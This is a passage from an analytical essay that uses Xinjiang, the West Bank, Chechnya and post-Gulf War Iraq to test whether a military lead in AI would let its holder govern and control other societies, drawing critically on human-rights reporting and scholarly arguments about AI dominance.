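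The Chinese government describes the camps as vocational training centres that taught Mandarin, law and job skills to people influenced by extremism. It announced in December 2019 that all the trainees had graduated. In a March 2019 white paper, it said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. If it detained about a million people, that is roughly 77 detainees for every terrorist it claimed to have arrested.

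It also says that Xinjiang has had no terrorist attack since December 2016, although state media reported that men with knives killed five people in Pishan county in February 2017. Zenz and Leibold agree that the number of known attacks fell. The government controls the news from Xinjiang and uses the word "terrorism" very broadly, so both the earlier violence and the decline are hard to measure. But a series of attacks as deadly as those of 2014 would be hard to hide for ten years.

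Mass detention cannot explain most of this decline, because known attacks had peaked in 2014 and were already rare by 2016. Tighter control of travel and the expansion of policing before Chen arrived may have contributed more to it. The camps might still have prevented later attacks, but there is no similar region without camps to compare Xinjiang with.

### Xinjiang in 2025 and 2026

By 2021 visitors reported fewer checkpoints and less razor wire. WBUR's *How China is breaking apart Uyghurs and their culture* (2026), which draws on reporting for the Financial Times, says that most of the camps have since closed, but that many prisons and detention centres remain open and the surveillance systems have grown. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) reports that hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims are still in prison. It also cites a Financial Times analysis from May 2026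 that found Xinjiang probably had the world's highest prison capacity relative to its population. The authorities therefore seem to have replaced much of the camp system with formal prison sentences.

Chinese authorities have also relaxed some rules while keeping the means to enforce them. Selected Uyghurs living abroad can now visit Xinjiang, but some said the authorities pressed them for information about activists. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) describes a study by C4ADS, an American research organisation, that examined more than 300,000 procurement records to trace digital surveillance in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Such records show what officials wanted to buy, but not how well it worked.

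The state also moves "surplus" rural workers into jobs. A 2020 white paper reported an average of 2.76 million transfers a year between 2014 and 2019, though one person can be transferred several times. Some workers no doubt wanted the wages, but someone who could be sent to a camp for refusing a job cannot freely consent to it. Human Rights Watch says that state-imposed forced labour still contributes to cars, solar panels, clothing and seafood.

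These transfers are evidence that a ruler can use surveillance to extract work as well as obedience. Picking cotton and sewing shirts are relatively easy to coerce, because a supervisor can count the bales and shirts. We can learn less from this case about work that depends on judgment, such as running a power station or advising a minister.

The state also extended its control to childbearing. Xinjiang's birth rate fell from about 16 per 1,000 people in 2017 to 8 in 2019, while China's fell from about 12 to 10. By 2021 Xinjiang's rate was about 6, below the national figure. The steepest falls were in mostly Uyghur areas, where officials enforced birth limits with fines, detention, sterilisation and contraceptive devices. The government says it was applying the same limits to everyone, and also credits later marriage and the defeat of extremism, but a change in preferences could not plausibly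 halve a birth rate in two years. Imprisonment must also have lowered births by separating couples, so the figures cannot show how much each measure contributed.

### Why nobody could organise a revolt

Bombing in Vietnam strengthened the Viet Cong, but detaining huge numbers of innocent people in Xinjiang did not produce an insurgency. One reason is that angry Uyghurs had nobody to join. Kalyvas's argument that indiscriminate violence drives people to the rebels depends on the rebels being able to protect them. Xinjiang had no guerrilla army, residents had few weapons, and the authorities began collecting passports in 2016. Countries such as Thailand have also sent back some Uyghurs who escaped.

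Fear also kept people from finding out who agreed with them. Former residents said they avoided discussing anything of substance, even with their families, and did not know which phone apps or websites the police considered illegal. Vague rules can deter more than clear ones because people avoid anything that might be forbidden. They also encourage people to misrepresent their views (preference falsification), so one cannot judge from the lack of open dissent how many Uyghurs the government has persuaded.

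China started with major advantages that a new conqueror would lack. It had ruled Xinjiang for decades, and residents already needed its identity cards for many everyday services. Han Chinese had grown from about 7 percent of the region's population in 1953 to 42 percent in 2020, so many residents were less likely to support a Uyghur revolt. After the 2009 riots, the government flew in nearly 30,000 police from 31 cities.

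China could also afford the cost. Xinjiang's spending on public security almost doubled in 2017, to about 58 billion yuan ($8.6 billion), or about $360 per resident. That was around 5 percent of the region's output but less than 0.1 percent of China's, and Beijing paid for most of the region's budget. At the same cost per person, policing 7.9 billion people would cost $2.9 trillion a year, and higher wages in many countries would raise that figure.

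China also had about 120 other citizens for every Uyghur, so it could bring in police from quiet provinces. If the United States ruled the rest of the world, it would have about 23 subjects for every American. It could not reinforce its police in the same way if unrest broke out across most of the world at once, unless machines did most of the policing.

### Whether technology replaced people

In 2017 the platform mainly directed officers to particular homes, but they still had to question people, search phones and make arrests. One official said colleagues had worked so hard to keep up with it that their eyes were red. Zenz and Leibold likewise judged that surveillance still depended in many ways on mass recruitment.

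The app also monitored the officers, scoring their performance and recording their location when they submitted information. A policeman who resented his orders would find it harder to skip a visit or patrol the wrong street. Monitoring officers may matter as much to a conqueror as watching the population, because it makes local recruits safer to employ.

AI in 2026 could take over much of what those officers did with the data. It could read messages on seized phones, compare a family's answers with earlier ones and monitor all of Urumqi's cameras at once. If checkpoints became rarer because cameras made them unnecessary, technology has already replaced some guards. But by the time checkpoints became rarer, the government had imprisoned many of the people most likely to lead a protest, and everyone else had seen what happened to them. Nobody outside the government knows how many police, informers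 and visiting officials it still needs to keep Xinjiang quiet.

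## Surveillance in the West Bank and delegated rule in Chechnya

China could fly police into Xinjiang from dozens of other cities, but Israel and Russia have controlled hostile populations by different means. Israel captured the West Bank in 1967 and monitors the roughly 3 million Palestinians there with some of the most elaborate surveillance systems any army uses. Russia fought two wars in Chechnya, a republic of about 1.5 million people, and then left a Chechen family to govern it.

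### Face recognition in Hebron

In one part of Hebron, about 800 Israeli settlers live among some 33,000 Palestinians under direct Israeli control. Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) describes three systems that soldiers use there:

- Wolf Pack is a database meant to hold a profile of every Palestinian in the West Bank, including relatives, number plates, permits and whether Israel wants to arrest them.
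- Blue Wolf is a phone app. A soldier photographs someone, and if the app finds a match it flashes a colour that means detain, arrest or let pass.
- Red Wolf is a face-recognition system at checkpoints. Cameras photograph people as they enter, and a soldier's computer shows whether they may go through. It also adds unfamiliar faces to its records without asking for consent.

Before Blue Wolf, a soldier who stopped a Palestinian had to phone an operator, and the Palestinian could wait a very long time for an answer. Soldiers came to rely on the app. Amnesty cites testimony that some soldiers without the app at a road junction pointed their guns at Palestinians they could not identify and threatened them.

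Building these systems took soldiers a lot of time. One former soldier said his unit had to take at least 1,500 photographs a week, according to Stars and Stripes (2021), which republished a Washington Post investigation. Units competed for prizes such as a night off. Children tended to pose, while older women often resisted. At the checkpoints, soldiers matched faces to identity cards by hand until Red Wolf recognised the people who passed regularly.

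Most of this evidence comes from residents and from soldiers who spoke to Breaking the Silence, an Israeli veterans' group that opposes the occupation. The army has acknowledged Blue Wolf, but Amnesty reported that the army had not confirmed that the app recognises faces.

Close surveillance was not always accurate. In one quarter of Hebron, where cameras stood about every hundred metres, a resident said that his six-year-old daughter dropped a teaspoon from the roof. Soldiers soon arrived and told him that they would cite him for throwing stones. In terms of the earlier inequality, the cameras had raised not only p but also q, the chance that people who obey are punished.

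The Israeli army said its operations were part of the fight against terrorism and of efforts to improve Palestinians' lives. After Amnesty's report, it told The Times of Israel that it carried out "necessary security and intelligence operations" (*Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians*). Amnesty accepts that some Israeli restrictions may have had legitimate security aims, but considers them grossly disproportionate and part of a system of apartheid, because they apply only to Palestinians. Israel rejects that charge.

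In 2022 the army also put a remote-controlled weapon above a Hebron checkpoint. It can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Vice's *Israel deploys AI powered turret in the West Bank* quotes an army statement that the trial was for dispersing crowds and did not include live ammunition. Two similar turrets stand above the al-Aroub refugee camp. Israel says the weapons save lives on both sides (McNeil, *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank*), while critics think they make it easier to prolong the occupation. A camp resident told Euronews (2022) that a soldier presses a button and the gun then "fires by itself". If he is right, the machine aims the gun and keeps the soldier out of range of stones, but someone still has to decide when to use it.

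### Phone calls in Microsoft's cloud

In August 2025, The Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Israel's military eavesdropping agency, Unit 8200, had been storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud since 2022. People in the unit described the goal as "a million calls an hour". According to leaked files, Microsoft's Dutch data centres held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, enough for about 200 million hours of audio.

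An ordinary wiretap records people the authorities already suspect, while an archive of everyone's calls also lets an officer listen to the earlier calls of someone who has just become a suspect. No army could listen to every call. If the average call lasted two minutes, a million calls an hour would need more than 33,000 people listening at once, so software has to choose which calls people listen to.

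The reports' sources said the archive had helped to plan air strikes in Gaza. One said that when the army wanted to arrest someone in the West Bank but lacked a good enough reason, it searched the archive for an excuse. Such searches would make punishment less selective.

Microsoft said it had not known about the surveillance of civilians and ordered an outside review. In September its president, Brad Smith, said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting. The company cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It kept its other contracts there, though some employees wanted it to end them all.

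The Israeli army had said in August that Microsoft was not working with it to store or process data. After the cut-off, an Israeli security official said the army had lost no operational capability. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had already moved the data. A foreign supplier could therefore disrupt the surveillance, but its leverage was small because other companies sold similar services.

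### Soldiers, permits, informants and the Palestinian Authority

According to Israeli press reports in 2025, the army had more than 20 battalions in the West Bank. At several hundred soldiers each, that is perhaps 10,000 to 15,000 troops, or three to five for every 1,000 Palestinians. The Palestinian Authority, which has governed the main Palestinian towns since the 1990s, has about 30,000 security personnel in the West Bank, or ten per 1,000. Palestinians therefore make up at least two-thirds of the combined total, a share similar to the police's in Malaya. These figures exclude Israel's border police and the settlers' armed guards.

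Israel could not always rely on local forces. From December 2024, Palestinian Authority forces fought militants in the Jenin refugee camp for about six weeks without gaining control of it. In January 2025 the Israeli army moved in and emptied the camp, along with the Tulkarm and Nur Shams camps. More than 30,000 people lost their homes or could not return to them. Where it faced the most armed resistance, Israel removed the population instead of relying on surveillance.

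The UN recorded about 240 Palestinians killed by Israeli forces or settlers in the West Bank in 2025. It also counted more than 1,800 settler attacks that caused injuries or damage, about five a day, and the attacks continued into 2026. The army reported a steep fall in serious Palestinian attacks in 2025. Technology alone cannot explain that fall, because the army was also raiding and emptying the camps at the time. Israel also does not use surveillance against settlers in the same way as it does against Palestinians. Issa Amro, a Palestinian activist in Hebron, said that the cameras "only have one eye", for watching Palestinians.

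Israel also controls people by deciding where they may go. Amnesty counts more than 100 types of permit. Before October 2023, more than 150,000 West Bank Palestinians worked in Israel or its settlements, most of them with permits. After the Hamas attack that month, Israel suspended nearly all of these permits and brought in workers from countries such as India and Thailand. This made Israel less dependent on Palestinian labour, but it could no longer pressure most workers individually by threatening to revoke their permits.

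Surveillance has not replaced informants, and may help Israel recruit them. Forty-three veterans of Unit 8200 said in 2014 that it had collected details of Palestinians' sexual orientation, illnesses and money troubles, which Israel could use to pressure them into informing. The army replied that it held the unit to high ethical standards.

The Palestinian Authority runs schools, hospitals, courts and police, and shares intelligence with Israel. Israel collects import taxes on the Authority's behalf, which normally provide more than 60 percent of its revenue. From May 2025 Israel withheld all of this money, and the Authority paid its employees only part of their salaries. Israel had long objected to the Authority's payments to the families of prisoners and attackers, and Israel's finance minister, Bezalel Smotrich, opposed the Authority's existence. Withholding the money made the client problem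 worse, because it weakened the police whose work Israeli soldiers would otherwise have to do. In polls, about four in five Palestinians wanted the Authority's president, Mahmoud Abbas, to resign.

### The barrier around Gaza

Gaza shows how much this presence on the ground matters. Israel withdrew its soldiers and settlers in 2005, and Hamas, an Islamist movement, took over two years later. Israel kept control of the airspace, the coast and most of the crossings, but neither it nor the Palestinian Authority had police patrolling Gaza's streets. Amnesty and many others still considered Gaza occupied, which Israel denied.

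In December 2021 Israel completed a new barrier around Gaza at a cost of about $1.1 billion. It had underground sensors, radar, cameras and remotely controlled machine guns. On 7 October 2023 Hamas used small drones to bomb the communications towers and the guns. Its snipers shot out cameras, and its fighters blasted or bulldozed gaps in the fence. Several hundred soldiers were holding the border against thousands of attackers, who killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Gaza's health ministry says Israel's subsequent war there killed more than 70,000 people.

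Israel had obtained a Hamas battle plan more than a year before the attack, and soldiers who watched the border cameras had reported unusual training. Senior officers thought that Hamas could not carry out such a plan and that it wanted calm for the time being. An AI system might have connected the warnings, but the officers would still have had to believe it.

Israel also had fewer ways to check what was happening in Gaza than in the West Bank, where the army can search a house or arrest a suspect the same night. The Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, later said it had found it hard to run agents in Gaza. The barrier was meant to block attacks without a presence inside the territory, and it depended on the soldiers behind it to stop anyone who got through.

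### How Moscow handed Chechnya to the Kadyrovs

Russia first tried to control Chechnya with its own army. The second Chechen war began in 1999, after Chechen rebels invaded neighbouring Dagestan and bombs killed almost 300 people in apartment buildings in Moscow and other cities. Human Rights Watch's *Swept Under* (2002) describes the intense bombardment that followed, which killed thousands of civilians. By the spring of 2000 Russian troops nominally held most of the republic. They then sealed off villages one after another and searched them for rebels. Human Rights Watch documented torture, killings and disappearances during these sweeps.

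In June 2000 Vladimir Putin put Akhmat Kadyrov in charge of Chechnya's civilian administration. Kadyrov was a Muslim cleric who had supported the rebels in the first war and then changed sides. He became president of the republic in 2003 and died in a bombing in May 2004. His son Ramzan, who ran the family's security force, became president in 2007, soon after he turned 30, the minimum age for the office.

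The Kadyrovs filled that force largely with former rebels. Russia passed formal amnesties in 2003 and 2006, but many fighters switched sides because one of the Kadyrovs personally promised to protect them. Rebels who surrendered to a Russian officer might disappear, but Kadyrov could give them a salary and a gun. The Kadyrovs lowered both q and c, what a person loses by obeying.

They treated those who fought on much more harshly. Local police burned the houses of at least two dozen families in 2008 and 2009 because relatives were allegedly insurgents, according to openDemocracy's *Chechnya the torchings*. Insurgents could hide in the mountains, but the police knew where their parents lived. In December 2014, after an attack in Grozny, the capital, Ramzan Kadyrov announced that the authorities would expel insurgents' families from Chechnya and demolish their homes. Putin said publicly that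 nobody, including Kadyrov, had the right to punish people without a court, but he left Kadyrov in office.

Israel also demolishes the homes of attackers' families, which provides some evidence on whether punishing relatives deters attacks. The economists Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor studied demolitions during the Palestinian uprising of 2000–05. They found that suicide attacks fell briefly after Israel demolished attackers' homes but rose after it demolished other houses solely for their location. This contrast fits Kalyvas's argument about selective and indiscriminate violence, if relatives think they can restrain a potential attacker.

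### Why Chechen units did better than Russian ones

*Are Coethnics More Effective Counterinsurgents?* (Lyall 2010) compares sweeps by pro-Russian Chechens with similar sweeps by Russians alone between 2000 and 2005, in the same war in which Lyall found that shelling briefly reduced attacks. Insurgent attacks fell by about 40 percent after the Chechen sweeps, relative to the Russian-only sweeps.

Lyall suggests that the Chechens did better because they belonged to the same networks of families and neighbours as the people they were searching. They could identify the insurgents, and villagers believed their threats against anyone who refused to cooperate. He calls the evidence tentative. Some of the Chechen soldiers had been rebels themselves, so they may have done better because they knew how the insurgents operated.

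Commanders may also have sent Chechens to places where they already had good information, though Lyall thinks differences in tactics do not explain the result. Like his study of shelling, this one counts attacks, a narrow measure of control.

AI could provide some of what the Chechen soldiers knew. Wolf Pack already records who is related to whom, and software could search such a database faster than an officer could ask around. But a database would not show that a cousin had quietly quarrelled with his family and might talk. The villagers' fear also depended on the soldiers still living nearby after the sweep. A robot garrison might create the same fear if people expected it to stay and to keep learning who had helped the rebels.

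Violence across the North Caucasus eventually fell substantially. *The Other Side of the COIN*, which treats Chechnya as a counterinsurgency success, gives 525 killed and wounded in the region in 2014 and an estimate of about 260 in 2015. Kadyrov's methods cannot account for all of the decline, because those figures cover several republics and many fighters had left for Syria.

### Kadyrov's position in 2026

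Russia has paid heavily for this arrangement. Federal transfers have covered about four-fifths of the Chechen government's budget. Kadyrov once said that total federal spending in Chechnya was about 300 billion roubles a year (roughly $4 billion) and that the republic could not survive for long without it.

That dependence has not made him fully obedient. In April 2015, after police from a neighbouring region killed a man in Grozny, he told his own officers to shoot at any outside forces operating in Chechnya without his knowledge. The interior ministry in Moscow called the order unacceptable, but he kept his job. Moscow could cut off his funding, but it would then have to deal with his armed men.

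Kadyrov has been most useful to Moscow in the war against Ukraine. OC Media's *Putin backs Kadyrov's nomination for a new term* (2026) reports that in April 2026 he told Putin that Chechnya had trained and sent more than 70,000 fighters. Many of them came from other parts of Russia. Kadyrov also claimed fast economic growth and 3.1 percent unemployment. Putin praised the republic's transformation and backed him for another term.

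Kadyrov took office again on 5 October after officially winning 99.85 percent of the vote, according to Kommersant's *Рамзан Кадыров вступил в должность главы Чечни на новый срок* (2026). That result is weak evidence of his legitimacy. Kildiyarova, in *Ритуал для Кремля. Как Чечня готовится к переизбранию Кадырова*, notes that Chechnya has no independent election observers and that human rights groups have reported forced turnout for years.

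According to unconfirmed reports, Kadyrov has had a serious disease of the pancreas since 2019, but he insists that he is well. In 2025 he said that he had asked to step down, and later that Putin had refused. RFE/RL's *Game Of (Chechen) Thrones* lists possible successors, including his eldest son, Akhmat, who became a deputy prime minister in January 2026 at 20. Kadyrov's eldest daughter, Aishat, was then 27 and could reach the minimum age of 30 for Chechnya's leader during her father's new five-year term, but Akhmat could not. If Kadyrov died soon, Moscow might therefore need a placeholder who could control rival clans and would later give up power.

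### What each government gets

Neither government has all five levels of control, and they are missing different ones.

| | Israel in the West Bank | Russia in Chechnya |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Prevents an organised army but not all attacks | Has prevented a separatist revival |
| Extraction | Takes land and can do without most Palestinian labour | Spends heavily but gets soldiers |
| Policy alignment | The Authority helps with security but opposes Israel abroad | Kadyrov supports Moscow abroad but often does as he likes at home |
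| Administration | Runs about 60 percent of the land directly, and the permit system | Leaves almost all of it to Kadyrov |
| Transformation | Has not won acceptance of its rule | Kadyrov has remade institutions to suit himself |
| Yearly cost | Perhaps $1.0–1.5 billion for troops alone | About $4 billion in all federal spending |
| Main local ally | The Palestinian Authority | Kadyrov and his armed men |

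The costs are not directly comparable. The Israeli figure of $330 to $500 per Palestinian is based on $100,000 per soldier, as in the earlier estimate of a garrison's cost, and leaves out intelligence, prisons, border police and the barriers. The Russian figure of more than $2,500 per resident includes pensions and hospitals that Moscow would help pay for in any poor region.

For its money, Moscow also gets Kadyrov's public support for Russian rule and his men's service in Russia's wars. Israel can stop a man at a checkpoint and know who his brothers are, but hardly any Palestinians would volunteer to fight for it. Some of this difference comes from what each government wants. Russia wants Chechens to be loyal citizens of a Russia that includes Chechnya, while Israel has settled its own citizens on land that Palestinians want for a state. An Israeli government that wanted more of that land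 could gain from Palestinians leaving, so it would have less reason to seek their cooperation.

Israel is better placed than Russia to survive the loss of its local ally. It has soldiers nearby, its own agents and control of the Palestinian population registry. If the Authority collapsed, Israel could still find most of the people it wanted to arrest, though it would have to decide who would run the schools, clinics and courts. The Authority also has a succession plan. In October 2025 Abbas, then 89, declared that his deputy, Hussein al-Sheikh, would take over temporarily if the presidency fell vacant. In Chechnya, much of the knowledge and most of the local force belong to men loyal to Kadyrov. Moscow could quickly appoint someone else, but those men might not obey him.

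## What arguments about a decisive AI advantage assume about control

Israel and Russia could each easily defeat the people they ruled, yet neither got everything it wanted from them. People who argue that the leader in AI could dominate the world seldom discuss this problem. Their full argument has four steps:

- A lead in AI gives one actor much better weapons than anyone else has.
- It uses them to disarm its rivals, including those with nuclear weapons.
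- The disarmed rivals do what it wants.
- They go on doing it indefinitely.

The claims about weapons are far from certain. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that an attacker would have to make sure nuclear retaliation could not do it disastrous harm, which would require several difficult technical achievements. If one state managed this, it would have military superiority over everyone else, but whether it also had political control would depend on the other two claims.

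### What the main texts claim

Bostrom's phrase "complete world domination" leaves unclear how much control the winner has, but his earlier paper *What is a Singleton?* (2005) is more specific. It describes a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. This agency, the singleton, can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major matters such as taxation and the allocation of territory, so it has at least the power of extraction. It could be a world government, but it could also be a machine that enforces a few basic rules and otherwise goes unnoticed. Bostrom thinks a big enough technological lead could produce a singleton because the leader could stop others from catching up, but he does not explain how the leader would get them to pay taxes.

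*Situational Awareness* (2024), a widely read essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that superior military technology would bring "complete dominance". Its main example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks in a 100-hour ground war and lost 31 of its own. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could be just as decisive. He also describes millions of police robots and nearly perfect lie detectors, but as tools a dictator would use on his own people.

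In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume only a "decisive military advantage". They argue against racing to build superintelligence, partly because a state that expected to lose might attack its rival's data centres first. Their argument would hold even if the winner could never govern any foreign territory, because a state has enough reason to fear a rival that could destroy it at will. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* similarly notes that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it.

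Patell and Guest use the most demanding definition, taken from forthcoming work by Coates. It says that a state has a decisive advantage if it can get the outcomes it prefers "across all levers of power" and keep that position indefinitely. This definition requires obedience and permanence, so better weapons alone are not enough to show that a state has such an advantage.

Writers can easily argue that AI would give its leader military superiority and then draw conclusions that require political control over other societies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) summarises what believers in AI dominance expect. The leader automates AI research, turns its lead into weapons and neutralises its opponents, after which it may be able to maintain "an unassailable world order". One text quoted in the paper compares the leader to the conquistadors, but they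 relied on local allies for most of their soldiers. Amadori and colleagues themselves note that the winner might not even remain stable at home.

### Whether disarmed rivals would obey

The best reason to expect obedience is that the winner could threaten leaders personally. Aschenbrenner imagines drone swarms that could kill every opposing leader and official, along with their families. A president who knew a drone could kill him that night would probably sign whatever the winner demanded. In the earlier inequality, h would be his life and p would be close to 1.

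A leader's signature would not make thousands of officials carry out the terms, and his own people might kill him for signing. Some leaders might also refuse to sign, just as Iran's clerics defied Trump by choosing Mojtaba Khamenei.

People must also believe that obedience will keep them safe, which is difficult when the winner can do anything it likes. Patell and Guest discuss this problem for rivals who might attack the United States before it gets powerful AI. They ask how Washington could convincingly promise not to threaten another country's survival, which they call "trampling." A penalty that would deter the United States from breaking its word today might be trivial once it had overwhelming power. Its intentions could also change with its leaders.

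A country deciding whether to hand over its last weapons would have the same doubts. Patell and Guest suggest that the rules governing AI systems' behaviour should include respect for other countries' sovereignty. They also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", which would make it difficult or impossible for the winner to trample other countries. Such guarantees lower q, the chance of suffering harm after obeying, but they may also lower h, because a winner that can no longer destroy a country loses that threat.

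The early Cold War shows that a state with a great advantage may be unwilling to use it. Only the United States had atomic bombs until 1949, yet the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948. Some American officers later favoured a preventive war, but President Eisenhower was appalled by the number of people it would kill. This is only a partial test, because the Soviet army could still have overrun much of Europe. A winner that had disarmed its rivals would have less to fear from using force, but it might still object to killing millions of people.

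### Whether obedience would last

A sole dominant power would not face foreign armies like those that ended German rule in France and Japanese rule in Korea. Bostrom notes that when one state goes bad, others can limit the damage by invading it, taking in its emigrants, or giving its people an example to follow. The subjects of a bad singleton would have no other states to help them in these ways, and he thinks surveillance and mind control might make the singleton "perpetually stable".

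However, some states gave up control because their domestic politics changed, as the Soviet Union did in Eastern Europe and Indonesia did in East Timor. Patell and Guest worry that a benign American government could become aggressive once it had the power to dominate others, but a later government could also become less willing to rule foreigners by force. A conqueror that wanted to rule permanently would have to control its own future governments as well as the people it conquered.

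The winners might also turn on each other. In the Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the world, Tom Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them can join together and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might hold such a group together, and that a government could stop part of its own country from breaking away. A coalition of several states would have more trouble staying together.

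### Dominating without governing

These problems matter less if the winner does not want to govern anyone. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale proposes a narrower test, which is whether an actor can keep advancing while stopping everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own, and might plausibly be willing to do so. Pimpale expects an actor that passes to dominate the world eventually. A treaty could be enough, if it put all advanced AI in one international project and punished countries that left.

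This aim is denial, and Aschenbrenner also wants little more than that from America's rivals. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he would have it offer China and others a deal. They would give up dangerous technology, and in return Washington would stay out of their internal affairs and share the peaceful benefits of AI.

A more ambitious winner might keep a worldwide monopoly on force and let countries govern themselves in other respects, but it would be hard to control force without also governing. States use force to collect taxes and carry out court orders, so a winner that disarmed the local police would have to decide which local laws its own machines enforced. If it disarmed only the armies and let the police keep their guns, it would still have to decide how to respond when a rebellion threatened a government. Doing nothing might let the rebels take over the laboratories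 it wanted to watch, but helping would make that government its client.

Davidson describes a winner that would not have to attack anyone. His model assumes that AI and robots let a country turn output into more workers, so a bigger economy grows faster. Output at time t is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is the starting output and k sets the speed. Suppose a country starts with 60 percent of world output and the rest of the world forms a single trading bloc.

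| Growth of the leader's economy | Growth of everyone else's | Leader's share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | None yet | 60% |
| 10 times | 2.5 times | 86% |
| 100 times | 2.9 times | 98% |

The leader needs more than half of world output for this to work, because otherwise the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson thinks a lead in AI might take the United States to about 70 percent. He mainly doubts whether the leader could stop others from copying its technology. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so American AI systems would probably direct German workers, for example, to build robots in Germany. Preventing that would take a large, coordinated effort and make everyone poorer for a while.

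A huge economic lead does not by itself bring control. The American economy was more than a thousand times the size of Afghanistan's when the Taliban took Kabul in 2021. But a leader with 98 percent of world output could pay people to cooperate, because 1 percent of its output would equal about half of what everyone else produced. It could also make obedience profitable, as Britain did for merchants in Argentina and Brazil. These incentives would work less well if AI had made other countries rich enough not to need the money.

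### Iraq after the Gulf War

Aschenbrenner ends his account of the Gulf War with the destruction of the Iraqi army. The next twelve years tested how well a victor can deny weapons to a country it does not govern.

The United States left Saddam Hussein in power. When Iraqis in the south and north rebelled in March 1991, he crushed them with what was left of his army, killing tens of thousands. The coalition had easily beaten that army, but Saddam could still use it to make Iraqis obey.

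In April the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and said sanctions would stay in place until it complied. American and British aircraft, at first with French help, patrolled no-fly zones over the north and south. They made more than 200,000 flights without losing a pilot to Iraqi fire.

The bombers missed most of Iraq's nuclear programme, but Iraq could not hide it from inspectors for long. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the war began, and inspectors later found more than twenty. The biological programme took longer to uncover. Until 1995, Iraq denied having made biological weapons. It admitted much more after Saddam's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected that August.

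The policy worked. Saddam did not invade Kuwait again, and after the 2003 invasion a large American-led search team concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, destroyed its chemical stockpile the same year, and stopped work on biological weapons by 1996. But before the invasion, Washington did not know that the policy had succeeded. Iraq had secretly destroyed many of the weapons without keeping proper records, so it could not prove that they were gone. Saddam also wanted Iran to think he might still have some.

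A clean inspection reassures a suspicious government less than one might expect. Let π be the chance it gives to hidden weapons before a search, and m the chance that inspectors would miss them. If the inspectors find nothing, the chance that the weapons exist is

π × m / (π × m + 1 − π)

Suppose officials are 80 percent sure that Iraq has hidden weapons, and inspectors would find any that exist four times out of five. If a search finds nothing, the officials should still think it 44 percent likely that the weapons exist. A second search of the same quality would reduce this to 14 percent, but only if it did not tend to miss the same hiding places.

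The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before four days of American and British bombing, and did not return until November 2002. They had found no banned stockpiles by March 2003, when the United States invaded. Many American officials had wanted Saddam gone for years, and uncertainty about Iraq's weapons helped them turn a policy of denying it those weapons into an attempt to remake the country.

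A winner with advanced AI would be harder to keep out than the weapons inspectors in Iraq were. It could watch every site continuously and send robots into any building, which would lower m. It might also be less patient than the United States was in the 1990s, because a hidden AI project, unlike Saddam's missing weapons, could threaten its supremacy.

### Whether policing AI research would turn into administration

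The Security Council set out to remove Iraq's weapons and ended up doing part of the work of governing the country. Inspections spread well beyond weapons factories. In 1992 inspectors waited outside the agriculture ministry for more than two weeks because they believed it held documents about missiles, and by 1998 they were demanding access to Saddam's palaces. The United States also used the inspections to spy on his security services. Officials in New York vetted Iraq's imports, and from 1996 the UN controlled the revenue from Iraq's legal oil exports. In the Kurdish north, UN agencies used some of that revenue to provide food and public services.

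The arms inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency are a more encouraging example. The agency has inspection agreements with more than 180 countries without governing any of them. But most of those countries do not want nuclear weapons. North Korea did, and it expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, ask what the "minimal amount of intervention" in other countries would be if the United States won an AI race and wanted to keep the world stable. They leave the question open and suggest that a victorious project could have its superintelligent AI answer it. They also warn that such a project might fail because the necessary measures would be too invasive for people to accept. Their ideas for finding foreign AI projects include tracking chips, monitoring the power supply of data centres, interviewing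 staff and noticing when experts stop publishing.

The less equipment a forbidden project needs, the more invasive the search for it has to be. Suppose a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips today, and better methods cut that number to a third every year. It would need about 400 chips after five years and two after ten. A satellite can spot a data centre with 100,000 chips, but 400 would fit in a basement and two in a desktop computer. To find those, the winner would have to search ordinary buildings, question programmers, and use informants to learn where to look. Someone would also have to decide which of the people it arrested were guilty.

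The problem might not become that bad. A ban on AI research would slow the discovery of better methods, and by Pimpale's test the winner has to stop only technology stronger than its own. If it stayed far enough ahead, it could safely tolerate a good deal of research elsewhere, unless even a weaker system could help someone make a plague that the winner had no defence against.

A small risk in each country would also add up. Suppose 30 countries could build such a system, and each has a 1 percent chance a year of doing so undetected. The chance that at least one succeeds within ten years is

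1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

To get this below 10 percent, the winner would have to reduce each country's yearly risk to about one in 3,000. It could do so with far less surveillance if those countries had their own reasons to keep the agreement, such as fear of the technology or a share in its benefits. Even denial takes far fewer resources when other countries actively cooperate.

### States, small groups and AI systems

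What the winner can do also depends on who the winner is. A state's officials, laws and public limit what it is willing to do. Pimpale gives the example of a disease that would kill 99 percent of people and spare a chosen few. A terrorist group might use it, but no democracy would, so it could give a decisive advantage only to the terrorists.

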